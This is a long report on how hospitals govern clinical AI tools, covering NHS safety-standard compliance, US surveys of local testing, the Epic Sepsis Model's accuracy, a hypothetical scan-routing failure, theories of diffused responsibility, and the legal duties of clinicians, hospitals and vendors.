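Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance, so an organisation can skip an assessment without immediate consequences. Some may not know which assessments they have skipped, because a trust can't tell what is missing without a list of its software. Of the 37 organisations that claimed an exemption from answering, many said that the information was inaccessible or that they had no central register of their systems.

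These explanations come from short written comments, and the researchers acknowledge that they would have learned more from interviews. NHS England gives a much more favourable account, describing a "mature digital clinical safety ecosystem" with thousands of trained officers. The two accounts are compatible, because the training typically takes 9 to 12 hours, according to Oskrochi and colleagues, and a trained officer may still have very little time to do assessments.

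### Whether the standards are at fault

Some people who work with the standards think the low compliance figures reflect the rules as much as the hospitals. Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, calls non-compliance "a data point, not a diagnosis". He argues that nobody has measured how much harm it causes, and that writing a safety case for an old system whose risks staff already know may be mere bureaucracy.

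Pavard also thinks that many organisations apply the standards too broadly. NHS guidance limits them to products that affect care in "real-time or near-real-time", which an ambulance trust and a service for long-term conditions might interpret differently. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that the original DCB0129 specification contains no such limit. If Pavard is right, some of the systems without documents never needed them, and compliance is better than it looks. But the trusts that reported only three systems had probably left many out, so compliance could be worse.

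His strongest point is that safety officers across the country duplicate work by writing down the same training needs and technical requirements for the same products. Oskrochi and colleagues want trusts to share assessments too, so they disagree with him less on this than the exchange suggests. Sharing would save less work for an AI tool that reads scans, because its accuracy can depend on each hospital's scanners, patients and routing rules.

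Pavard is less persuasive about manufacturers. He suggests that many products have a safety case that the hospital never requested or didn't keep. That would make the products safer than the figures imply, but a hospital that hasn't read the manufacturer's list of hazards can't do much to guard against them.

He also says there's no published evidence that employing more safety officers improves patients' outcomes, and that the work takes clinicians away from patients. These points are a fair warning against simply hiring more officers, but they don't help a trust decide what to do about a new AI tool that nobody has assessed.

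Both sides have commercial interests. Pavard's company sells compliance services, and *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) mentions commercial work in the field by two members of its research team.

### The review of the standards

NHS England is reviewing both standards, whose current versions date from 2018. It held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts between January and July 2025. Every group wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. Participants favoured stricter rules for high-risk products and more flexibility elsewhere, which is close to Pavard's position. Like Oskrochi and colleagues, they also wanted better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards.

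The groups named AI governance as a critical gap and said monitoring after deployment needed strengthening. NHS England has issued a consultation questionnaire and plans to publish a report on the responses, with a proposed approach to revising the standards. Until it changes them, organisations have to apply the 2018 versions to AI products that update far more often than the software of that time.

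The problem has already surfaced with AI scribes. *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (Khozam, 2025) reports that NHS England told organisations to stop using unregistered scribes. Grimes and Oskrochi say NHS England's letter about these tools revealed how many clinicians didn't know their legal obligations.

There is less evidence about imaging. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that one NHS trust developed from problems that recurred as it introduced AI tools, mainly one for detecting fractures. The problems included gaps in safety, procurement and monitoring. A trust that studies and publishes its own gaps may well be more careful than most, but evidence from one trust can't show how common such gaps are.

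### Local testing in American hospitals

American surveys have asked hospitals what checks they carry out. This is closer to what matters for patients than whether a document exists, but the answers are self-reported.

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* describes a summer 2022 survey in which 44% of 491 respondents said they used AI imaging tools in patient care. Among the hospitals using FDA-cleared tools, 26% had tested all of them on images from their own patients, 18% had tested some, 21% had tested none, and 24% weren't sure.

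Once the tools were in use, 31% of these hospitals monitored them on a set schedule with defined measures. Another 34% monitored them periodically or when issues arose, and 23% did no monitoring. Waiting for issues is a poor way to find missed clots. And 28% said they always consulted other hospitals already using a tool, which is sensible but provides little protection if those hospitals haven't tested it either.

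These data are more than four years old, and Pew warns that practice has changed significantly. The best newer figures are for a different kind of AI, predictive models connected to the electronic health record, such as deterioration scores. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals in a national survey said they used such models in 2024. The survey asked specifically about evaluation with the hospital's own data, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*.

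| Type of check, 2024 | Done for all or most models | Done for some or few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Few hospitals seem to have said they did none of a given check. More didn't know whether they did it, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. Somebody else in those hospitals may have been monitoring the models without that person's knowledge.

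Three-quarters of the hospitals said that more than one group or person was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and over half named at least three. Chang and colleagues compare this with financial firms, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each have a separate job in checking the same models. If a hospital's committees and department heads instead share one job without dividing it up, this may lead to diffusion of responsibility. The survey doesn't show which arrangement the hospitals have.

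Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals checking all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. But only about half of the invited hospitals responded, and those with nothing to report may have been less likely to reply. Hospitals are also acquiring more AI tools that need checking. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images.

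Published accounts of AI deployments are bleaker. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live is too strong. A study can leave out a monitoring arrangement that exists, particularly if the researchers stopped collecting data soon after launch, and 12 studies are too few to represent hospitals in general.

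*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a broader survey of published reviews, concludes more cautiously that oversight after deployment exists but is "incompletely specified" and uneven in practice. This fits better with the American survey, in which most hospitals reported at least some monitoring.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when that risk passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before independent researchers published a large test of its accuracy.

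In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues reported such a test in JAMA Internal Medicine, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of them. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model gave an alert in 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Just 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had failed to give antibiotics promptly, so it added little to what doctors had already noticed.

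Wong and colleagues also calculated how often the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. The result was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents.

Epic objected that the study hadn't allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The study covered only one health system, and the results could be better elsewhere. But if the model needs local tuning to work properly, a hospital that switches it on without a local assessment can't rely on the company's figures, which is the kind of problem DCB0160 is meant to catch.

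A 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues suggests why the model could look better than it was. When they included scores from the whole hospital stay, it ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model may partly have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected an infection, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered.

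*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the model among documented cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which responsibility for checking a clinical AI system is unclear or nobody exercises it. The model's spread may also have reassured each new hospital, because so many others were already using it, though nobody has shown what those hospitals' committees were thinking. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) links poorly validated sepsis tools to alert fatigue.

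Independent evidence is still scarce for newer products, including those that regulators have reviewed. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the AI devices cleared or approved by the FDA to a registered prospective trial. The three in the title had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Many of the others will have had some test of accuracy, which is less demanding, and the searches may have missed studies that didn't name the device.

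Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, with a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Training it locally should help with the differences between hospitals, but it also leaves each hospital with more of the work. Two years later, 29% of American hospitals with predictive AI still didn't report having checked most of their models for accuracy on their own data.

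## How responsibility spreads across radiology, IT and vendors

Testing a sepsis model on a hospital's own patients requires someone who understands the model, has access to the data and can switch the model off if it does badly. Often no single person or department can do all three. The same problem recurs throughout the life of an AI tool, because one party knows how to do a job, another has access to the system and a third has the authority to decide. They have to talk to each other to get the job done, and each can easily assume that the other two have already talked.

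### Eight jobs and who can do them

The table shows a plausible division of work for a radiology tool that a hospital has bought, though hospitals vary. The last column shows who could decide, whether or not anyone has told them to.

| Job | Who has the knowledge | Who has the access | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool | Radiologists know the clinical need; the vendor knows how it tested the tool | Procurement staff, who receive the bids | Governance committee and procurement |
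| Test it locally | Radiologists and medical physicists | IT, which holds old scans; the vendor, which controls trial copies | Governance committee |
| Integrate it | PACS staff and the vendor's engineers | IT | IT managers |
| Configure it | The vendor knows the threshold; radiographers know the scan protocols | Radiographers name the protocols; IT writes the routing rules | Radiology department |
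| Update it | Vendor | Vendor and IT | The vendor decides what to release; the hospital may be able to refuse |
| Monitor it | Radiologists can judge the tool's answers | IT has the logs; radiology has the reports | Governance committee, if it has assigned the job |
| Investigate a fault | Radiologists know the case; the vendor knows the model | IT and the vendor each hold some of the records | The hospital for the incident; the vendor for the product |
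| Withdraw it | Whoever has been monitoring it | IT | Governance committee |

Even before a hospital buys an AI tool, different people may have the authority to choose it and the knowledge to judge it. For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (2025), Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson interviewed people who help to govern AI in American and British radiology departments. A British radiologist said that procurement staff score a vendor's written evidence and have no real mechanism for testing each tool on the hospital's own data. A clinical scientist described a radiologist who had already put some AI tools into use and who took a CE mark, the European sign that a product meets legal requirements, as proof that a tool would work on their own hospital's patients.

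Monitoring is split between the vendor, which understands the model, and the radiologists, who see its answers but not how it produces them. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025), radiologists said that a hospital's rules on patient data can stop the vendor from seeing the scans it would need to check its own tool. One radiologist said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback.

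An investigation can stall because nobody has looked at the cases together. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, that outlines arteries in the neck and brain. Imaging specialists using the tool reported its failures one by one, and each looked like a separate problem. At an annual review, the team that ran the tool found that most failures came from the large, thinly sliced images that a new type of scanner often produced.

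Doctors can also be able to switch off a tool when it isn't clear that the decision is theirs to make. One British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues that some staff had turned off a stroke-detection tool, apparently because nobody had consulted them before introducing it.

### The scans that never reach the tool

A hypothetical hospital does 20 chest scans a day for suspected clots, half on each of two scanners. As in the earlier example, 15% of the patients have a clot and the tool has a sensitivity of 0.88. One Monday, a radiographer tidies up the list of protocols on one scanner and changes "CT chest PE" to "CTPA", a common abbreviation for the same scan. The routing rule still matches only the old name. From then on, that scanner's 10 scans a day go to PACS as usual, but no copies go to the AI tool.

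Each party sees something reassuring:

- The radiographer sees the images arrive in PACS, which is what is supposed to happen.
- IT sees a healthy server with no errors and no backlog.
- The vendor sees no failed jobs, because a scan that never arrives can't fail. The daily count has halved, but the vendor doesn't know how many scans the hospital did.
- The radiologist sees no flag and reads that as a negative result.
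- The governance committee has no incident to discuss.

After 30 days, 300 scans have bypassed the tool. About 45 of those patients had a clot, and the tool would have flagged about 40 of them. The radiologists will find most of the clots without it. If they find 90%, they will miss four or five, most of which the tool would have flagged. Other patients will wait longer for a diagnosis because their scans didn't move up the list.

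A radiologist would find the change hard to notice. The tool normally flags about a quarter of scans, so someone who reads one of these scans a day expects a flag every four days on average, and now gets one every eight. But even when the tool is working, there is about a 10% chance that eight scans in a row will have no flag.

Anyone who compared the number of scans done with the number the tool had processed would find the fault in minutes. The radiology department has the first number, and the second is on the AI server. It would also help if the tool marked every scan it had processed but not flagged, like the grey mark in the US clot study, although the radiologist would still have to notice when the mark was missing.

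Routing rules are fragile because they depend on labels that have never been very reliable. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns that scan names vary a lot and change easily, and that headers may be incomplete. It suggests using another AI tool to recognise the body part from the images. That would probably have prevented this failure, but it would give the hospital one more tool to look after. Most hospitals apparently don't do this yet, since *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* (2026) reports that routing still depends largely on the labels.

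Something very similar has happened at the Mayo Clinic, where Cook and colleagues look after 17 AI tools that the clinic built itself. For two of them, the number of scans processed each week fell to zero. In one case, the description of a series of MRI images had changed and no longer matched the routing rule. The team asked the MRI technologists, found the cause and corrected the rule. In the meantime, IT support staff ran the tool on request. In the other case, a change to the technical systems had cut off the scans. The clinic formally retired that tool because another model was already available for the same job.

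The Mayo team found these faults because it received a weekly email with the number of scans each tool had processed. Circumstances also helped. The counts fell to zero, which is easier to spot than a fall by half. Both tools produce something that doctors wait for, such as an outline of the prostate for planning radiotherapy, so a missing result would eventually have led to a complaint. Before the team stepped up its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to tell it that results were missing. Doctors would not wait in the same way for a tool that flags only some scans. Mayo had also built the tools itself, so the people who understood them worked for the same organisation as those who could change the routing.

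Scans can also go missing with a commercial tool. In *Before Deployment*, Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) followed the early trials of a brain MRI tool at a Danish hospital. In the first hands-on session, staff sent it 11 cases and none had finished after an hour. When staff uploaded scans by hand, one of the image sequences needed to detect a stroke didn't transfer properly. Switching to automatic transfer solved the problem. Staff noticed the problem quickly because a neuroradiologist, a researcher and a project coordinator were watching the results come in, which nobody does in routine use.

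A research trial can make someone responsible for the scans an AI tool fails to process. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the protocol for a UK trial of fracture-detection AI, describes a plan to keep a central log of these X-rays. Research teams at each site will monitor how staff use the tool, and PACS teams will provide additional oversight. Outside a trial, a hospital would have to find other people to do this work.

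*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (2024), which describes a platform for running AI imaging tools, points out that a technically successful deployment doesn't guarantee accurate answers, even if all the scans arrive. An IT specialist in an English hospital described an AI tool's output as a column that shows "a yes or a no", much like any other hospital data. This is a fair description from the IT department's point of view.

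### Who radiology staff think is responsible

Between March 2024 and March 2025, Ganesh and colleagues interviewed 22 people from 15 institutions. Half of the people were in the US and half in the UK. Eight were radiologists and eight were medical physicists or other radiation specialists. The rest were researchers, company staff and a former regulator.

Almost all of them agreed that the clinician who uses the tool has final responsibility for what happens to the patient. They typically described this person as whoever had "signed the report" or "acted on the report". Some gave legal reasons, others cited professional duty, and some pointed out that vendors weren't willing to take responsibility. One clinical scientist thought that nobody should be responsible if everyone had done their best in good faith.

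Participants disagreed about who should monitor the tool. Some said each department should do it, while others wanted the NHS or an independent body to take over. A British clinical scientist saw little point in planning the monitoring until people agreed whose job it was. One American radiologist said their hospital relied on vendors to report how well the tools performed because it lacked the resources to check. Another said a department could suddenly realise it had five tools and was "not really tracking quality for any of these".

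So the participants could say who is responsible for a patient's diagnosis, but not who will check next month whether the tool still works. A hospital may assume that whoever is responsible for the diagnosis is also responsible for checking the tool. The radiologist who signs reports all day is then the only safeguard, with no time set aside to count missing scans.

Volunteers do much of the governance. Ganesh and colleagues found that motivated staff tended to start the committees, sometimes with help from medical students and doctors in training. Some British participants had applied for short-term grants. Medical physicists, who already check the quality of imaging equipment, complained that hospitals overlooked them when buying AI. A trainee who sets up a monitoring spreadsheet will probably change jobs within a few years, and the monitoring will then continue only if someone else chooses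 to take it on.

None of the interview participants worked in IT, so the study can't show whether IT staff thought missing scans were their problem. Most of the American participants worked at academic hospitals, which tend to have more money and expertise than others.

Most of the 16 radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed in 2024 thought the vendor and the hospital should share responsibility for monitoring. Several thought the hospital should take more of it, and one said vendors couldn't be left to "mark their own homework". These views seem more settled than those Ganesh and colleagues heard, but agreeing to share monitoring doesn't determine who does which part. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring their tools at all, largely because many of their projects were still in early testing. One had done monitoring work without pay or recognised time. Another said nobody had defined an "AI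 adverse event", so it was unclear what to report to the vendor.

Chow and colleagues chose radiologists who had experience of AI or an interest in it. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of them. Departments without an enthusiast may well do less.

*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) draws on 34 interviews with hospital staff, this time including IT staff, at five sites in a trial of a tool that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the list. Some interviewees again accepted that clinicians stay accountable but didn't know who would be liable if the AI contributed to a mistake. One consultant complained that regulators, NHS bodies and professional societies each had their own guidance, some of it out of date. A hospital that looks to outside bodies to settle who does what may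 find that responsibility is divided among them too.

All three studies are small, and none can show how common these arrangements are. But they agree that the clinician is accountable for the patient, and none found a settled arrangement for looking after the tool.

### Four theories of the problem

Philosophers and social scientists have several overlapping theories of what goes wrong when responsibility is unclear, but the theories explain the failure differently.

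**The problem of many hands** arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it's hard to hold any of them accountable. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems. In the routing example, a radiographer changed a name, somebody in IT wrote a rule without an alarm, the vendor didn't offer a warning about missing scans, and the committee never asked for one. Each contribution was small and looked reasonable at the time, though an investigator could trace them all with enough effort.

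Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a **responsibility gap**, because they can behave in ways their makers and operators can't predict or control. We normally blame people only for what they could control, so there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, however thorough the investigation.

The routing failure isn't a gap in this sense, because the rule did exactly what somebody had written. A clot the tool misses for reasons nobody can explain is a better candidate. But even then, the hospital knew the tool would miss some clots, and people can be responsible for preparing for errors even if they can't predict each one.

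*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) uses **diffusion** to mean that several parties could be responsible and nothing determines which of them is. This is broader than the effect Darley and Latané tested, because it concerns where responsibility lies as well as whether people feel it. The paper distinguishes three kinds: causal diffusion, where it is unclear what produced the outcome; moral diffusion, where it is unclear who ought to answer for it; and legal diffusion, where it is unclear who is liable.

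Causal, moral and legal responsibility can fall on different people. In the routing example, the radiographer's change caused the failure, but the moral responsibility may belong to whoever should have set up a check, and a patient's lawyer may start with the radiologist or the hospital. Bleher and Braun describe similar overlaps in German hospitals even without AI. The head physician is legally responsible for the department, and management is legally responsible for the staff and equipment. Depending on the contracts, the treating doctor, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may be responsible for a bad outcome.

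Unlike Matthias, Bleher and Braun think responsibility gaps are avoidable. They think a gap results when people manage diffusion badly, and they point out that reopening the question of who is responsible can lead to a fairer arrangement. Their view is more useful to a hospital, since most of the jobs in the table are ordinary work that someone could take on.

The **moral crumple zone** is a different injustice, in which a person takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Madeleine Elish made the comparison in 2019 with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. On this account, people find someone to blame too easily, and choose the wrong person or stop at the first one.

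### Duty before an accident and blame after it

In the same hospital, responsibility can be spread too thinly at one time (diffusion) and fall too heavily on one person at another (the crumple zone).

Before anyone is harmed, the radiographer, IT, the vendor, the radiologists and the committee could each be responsible for making sure that scans reach the tool, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. After a patient dies of a missed clot, it is easy to identify who missed it because the report is signed. It is harder to find out who stopped the scan from reaching the tool, because the routing rule is unsigned and the person who changed the protocol name may have forgotten doing it by the time someone investigates.

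Smith, Birchley and Ives, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that clinicians already serve as a "moral crumple zone" for software companies, absorbing blame that would otherwise reach the company. A company sells its system as able to do things a doctor can't, then says the doctor makes the final decision. The doctor often can't tell whether the system is right, so either following or overruling it may be a mistake. They conclude that the company should share the moral responsibility, partly because a company that escapes blame has less reason to make its product safe. They also argue that a hospital's insurance doesn't adequately protect the doctor, since a lawsuit can damage a doctor's career and wellbeing whoever pays.

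Their argument works well for systems like IBM's Watson for Oncology, their main example, which ranked cancer treatments by processing more information than a doctor could. It is weaker for a clot detector, because a radiologist has the same images as the tool and the training to read them, so it's reasonable to expect them to find a clot that the tool missed. The argument is strongest for the routing rule, which the radiologist couldn't see and had no reason to think about. An investigation could fairly conclude that the radiologist missed a visible clot, but stopping there would be unfair and wouldn't help the next patient.

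Fear of blame also affects how people use the tool. Stavropoulou and colleagues interviewed hospital staff who had learned in training that they remained responsible for the accuracy of their reports. Radiographers tended to go along with the AI when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm. This protects them from later being accused of ignoring a warning. But it doesn't help with scans that the tool never received, and it may send more patients for unnecessary CT scans.

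Staff at the Danish hospital worried that someone could later use the AI's output to blame them for not acting on it. At a planning workshop in 2023, a radiographer asked what would happen if a neurologist acted on a wrong flag: "who carries that?" A senior neurologist replied that the decision stays with the doctor. That reply leaves open who checks that the right images have reached the tool, the problem that had held up the first trial.

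When a clinician is responsible for each patient, the patient knows whom to ask, and the clinician has a strong reason to look carefully before the report goes out. A hospital can keep this arrangement and still make someone else responsible for looking after the tool.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Responsibility can diffuse even when nobody is confused or lazy, as the sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in 1985 with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) illustrates it with a broken traffic light on a busy road. Every driver would benefit if somebody phoned the authorities, but one call is enough, so each driver would prefer someone else to make it.

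Suppose *N* parties could each fix a problem. If at least one acts, every party gets a benefit *b*. Anyone who acts also loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They all choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

A party that acts always gets *b* − *c*. A party that waits gets *b* if at least one other party acts, and nothing otherwise. If each party waits with probability *q*, all the others wait with probability *q*^(*N* − 1), so waiting is worth *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) on average. In equilibrium, acting and waiting must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would choose the better option. This gives *q*^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

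If acting costs a fifth of what it gains, so that *c*/*b* is 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Parties who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Adding parties makes the problem more likely to go unfixed, even though any of them could fix it and all of them want it fixed. In very large groups, the chance that nobody acts approaches *c*/*b*, or 20%.

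The model assumes that all the parties know about the problem, face the same burdens and benefits, can't talk to each other and care only about their own outcomes. It also assumes that any one of them can solve the problem alone. A hospital differs on every point. IT can correct a routing rule in minutes, while a radiologist might spend a morning finding out whom to phone. Most of the benefit goes to patients. In the routing example, the parties haven't noticed anything yet, so the model doesn't yet apply. It fits a later stage better, when several people have begun to suspect that the tool is flagging fewer scans and each wonders whether to raise it.

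Experiments support only part of the prediction. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that cases where nobody volunteered became rarer instead of more common. In a larger experiment with groups of 3 to about 100 people, Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, found that individuals' willingness to volunteer neither rose nor fell steadily as groups grew. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as an illustration of the incentive to wait, not as a prediction of how a hospital's staff will behave.

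Groups can do better than the model partly because some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues gave $10 to all but one member of a group, then asked whether anyone would give up a small sum so that the remaining person got some money too. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, which the researchers took as a sign that they wanted to be the one who helped. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the group would learn who had paid, and lowest when it cost $4 and was anonymous.

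The people who set up AI committees in their own time may be of this type, but relying on them is risky. If 15% of staff are like this, a random group of five has about a 56% chance of including at least one. Monitoring a tool also takes a lot of effort that mostly goes unseen, and this kind of work attracted the fewest volunteers in the experiment. The monitoring never ends, whereas the traffic light needs only one phone call.

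### What a named owner changes

If the hospital names one person to check that scans reach the tool, *N* becomes 1. That person has nobody else to wait for, so in the model the chance that nobody acts falls to zero. Naming someone also changes the payoffs, because that person will have to explain any missed check.

An owner will sometimes be on holiday or forget the weekly check. If the owner misses one week in ten, there is a 10% chance each week that nobody does it, slightly worse than the model's 9% for three parties with no owner. But the owner knows that the check is still theirs the following week, while three parties without an owner may each take a quiet week as a sign that one of the others has dealt with it. A named deputy would cover most of the owner's absences, provided it's clear when the deputy takes over.

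The model also works only if the owner can act. A radiologist who is named as owner but has no server logs, protected time or say over the routing rules can be blamed for failures but can do little to prevent them. Clinical safety officers in England, who have little time for each system, may already be in this position. Even a well-placed owner won't understand everything about the tool, and doesn't need to. To oversee the routing rule, the owner needs the two scan counts every week, a message from the radiographers before they rename a protocol, and the authority to tell every radiologist that the tool is not receiving scans.

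## What law and contracts require of each party

A hospital can name one person to oversee an AI tool, but courts and regulators don't have to follow that choice. They apply their own rules about which duties each party owes, and to whom. Contracts can then change who ends up paying.

### Four kinds of accountability

Agyei distinguishes between legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, which people often confuse. At the hypothetical hospital where a renamed protocol stopped half the chest scans from reaching the clot detector, all four could apply if a patient died of a clot that the radiologist had missed.

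| Kind | Question | Who answers it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Does anyone owe the family compensation? | A court, or the parties in a settlement | Damages |
| Professional accountability | Is the radiologist fit to practise? | The General Medical Council in the UK, a state medical board in the US | A warning, conditions or loss of the licence |
| Institutional governance | Who should have compared the scan counts? | The hospital | A new procedure, a named owner or withdrawal of the tool |
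| Regulatory oversight | Does the product meet device law, and has the vendor reported what it must? | The FDA or its British or European counterparts | A correction, a recall or a penalty |

A party can face consequences under one set of rules but not another. An NHS trust normally pays for the negligence of the doctors it employs, so a radiologist may owe the patient's family nothing and still face a professional investigation. Similarly, a vendor can satisfy the regulator and still lose in court.

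Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" to mean a gap in how responsibilities are assigned and carried out, not a lack of applicable law. The routing failure fits this description because a good deal of law applies to it, but none of it requires a particular person to compare two numbers every Monday.

### Clinicians and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused them harm. A radiologist can miss a clot without falling below that standard if a reasonably competent colleague might have missed it too.

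Courts learn what competent doctors do largely from the testimony of other doctors. In England, the Bolam case of 1957 established that doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts. Normalised deviance can therefore influence the legal standard of care. If radiologists in many departments came to skim scans that the AI hadn't flagged, expert witnesses could truthfully say that skimming is normal.

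Judges can reject a profession's accepted practice, though they seldom do. The House of Lords ruled in Bolitho (1997) that an accepted practice must have a logical basis. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient a simple glaucoma test, even though their profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

It isn't settled how AI changes the standard. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that there are few precedents in fields like radiology. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, said that healthcare providers in most US states remain liable if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, warns in *For health AI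 to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that doctors probably increase their risk when they rely on tools whose developers disclose little about them.

### What hospitals have to do

Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and they can also be liable for their own. In 1991, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that hospitals must keep their equipment safe, select competent doctors, oversee patient care, and adopt and enforce adequate policies. A hospital that buys an AI tool without testing it, or runs it for years without monitoring it, could plausibly be breaching these duties. Most NHS systems lack safety assessments, and this could also matter in court, though a claimant would still have to show that an assessment would have prevented the harm.

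The EU's AI Act is much more specific. It classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk, because the device rules already require an outside body to assess it. Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a high-risk system must:

- use it according to the vendor's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure the input data suit the tool's purpose, as far as the hospital controls them
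- monitor the tool on the basis of the vendor's instructions
- suspend it, and tell the vendor and the authorities, if there is reason to think it poses a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the hospital controls them

These duties would only partly cover the routing failure, because the scans that reached the tool were suitable and the problem was that others didn't reach it. If the vendor's instructions don't mention comparing scan counts, a hospital could follow them and still miss the fault. The duty to give overseers authority and support would probably help more, because someone with time and access to the logs might think of the comparison unprompted.

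Hospitals have more time to prepare because the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage, they apply from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply directly, so even the 2028 date may not hold.

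The US has no federal equivalent of Article 26. The FDA regulates the device, not how a hospital organises its use. Some states have their own rules, which can place duties on the clinician. Since September 2025, for example, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients they are using it. The UK has no general AI act either. The Care Quality Commission enforces legal standards for safe care and good governance in English hospitals, but these standards don't mention AI.

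### What vendors have to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. This duty starts on the same dates as the hospital's.

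A strict regulator might decide that a clot detector fails this test if a scan it never received looks the same as a scan it found clear, because the radiologist then can't tell that anything went wrong. Staying aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since wrong advice can mislead even doctors trained in AI.

Post-market surveillance is already compulsory. Under EU device law, vendors must collect data on a product's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Great Britain tightened its own rules in June 2025. But the vendor often can't see the patients, so it relies on hospitals to report problems. Article 26 will require hospitals to monitor according to the vendor's instructions. The vendor and the hospital can therefore each meet the letter of their legal duties while waiting for the other to act, so the rules themselves can diffuse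 responsibility.

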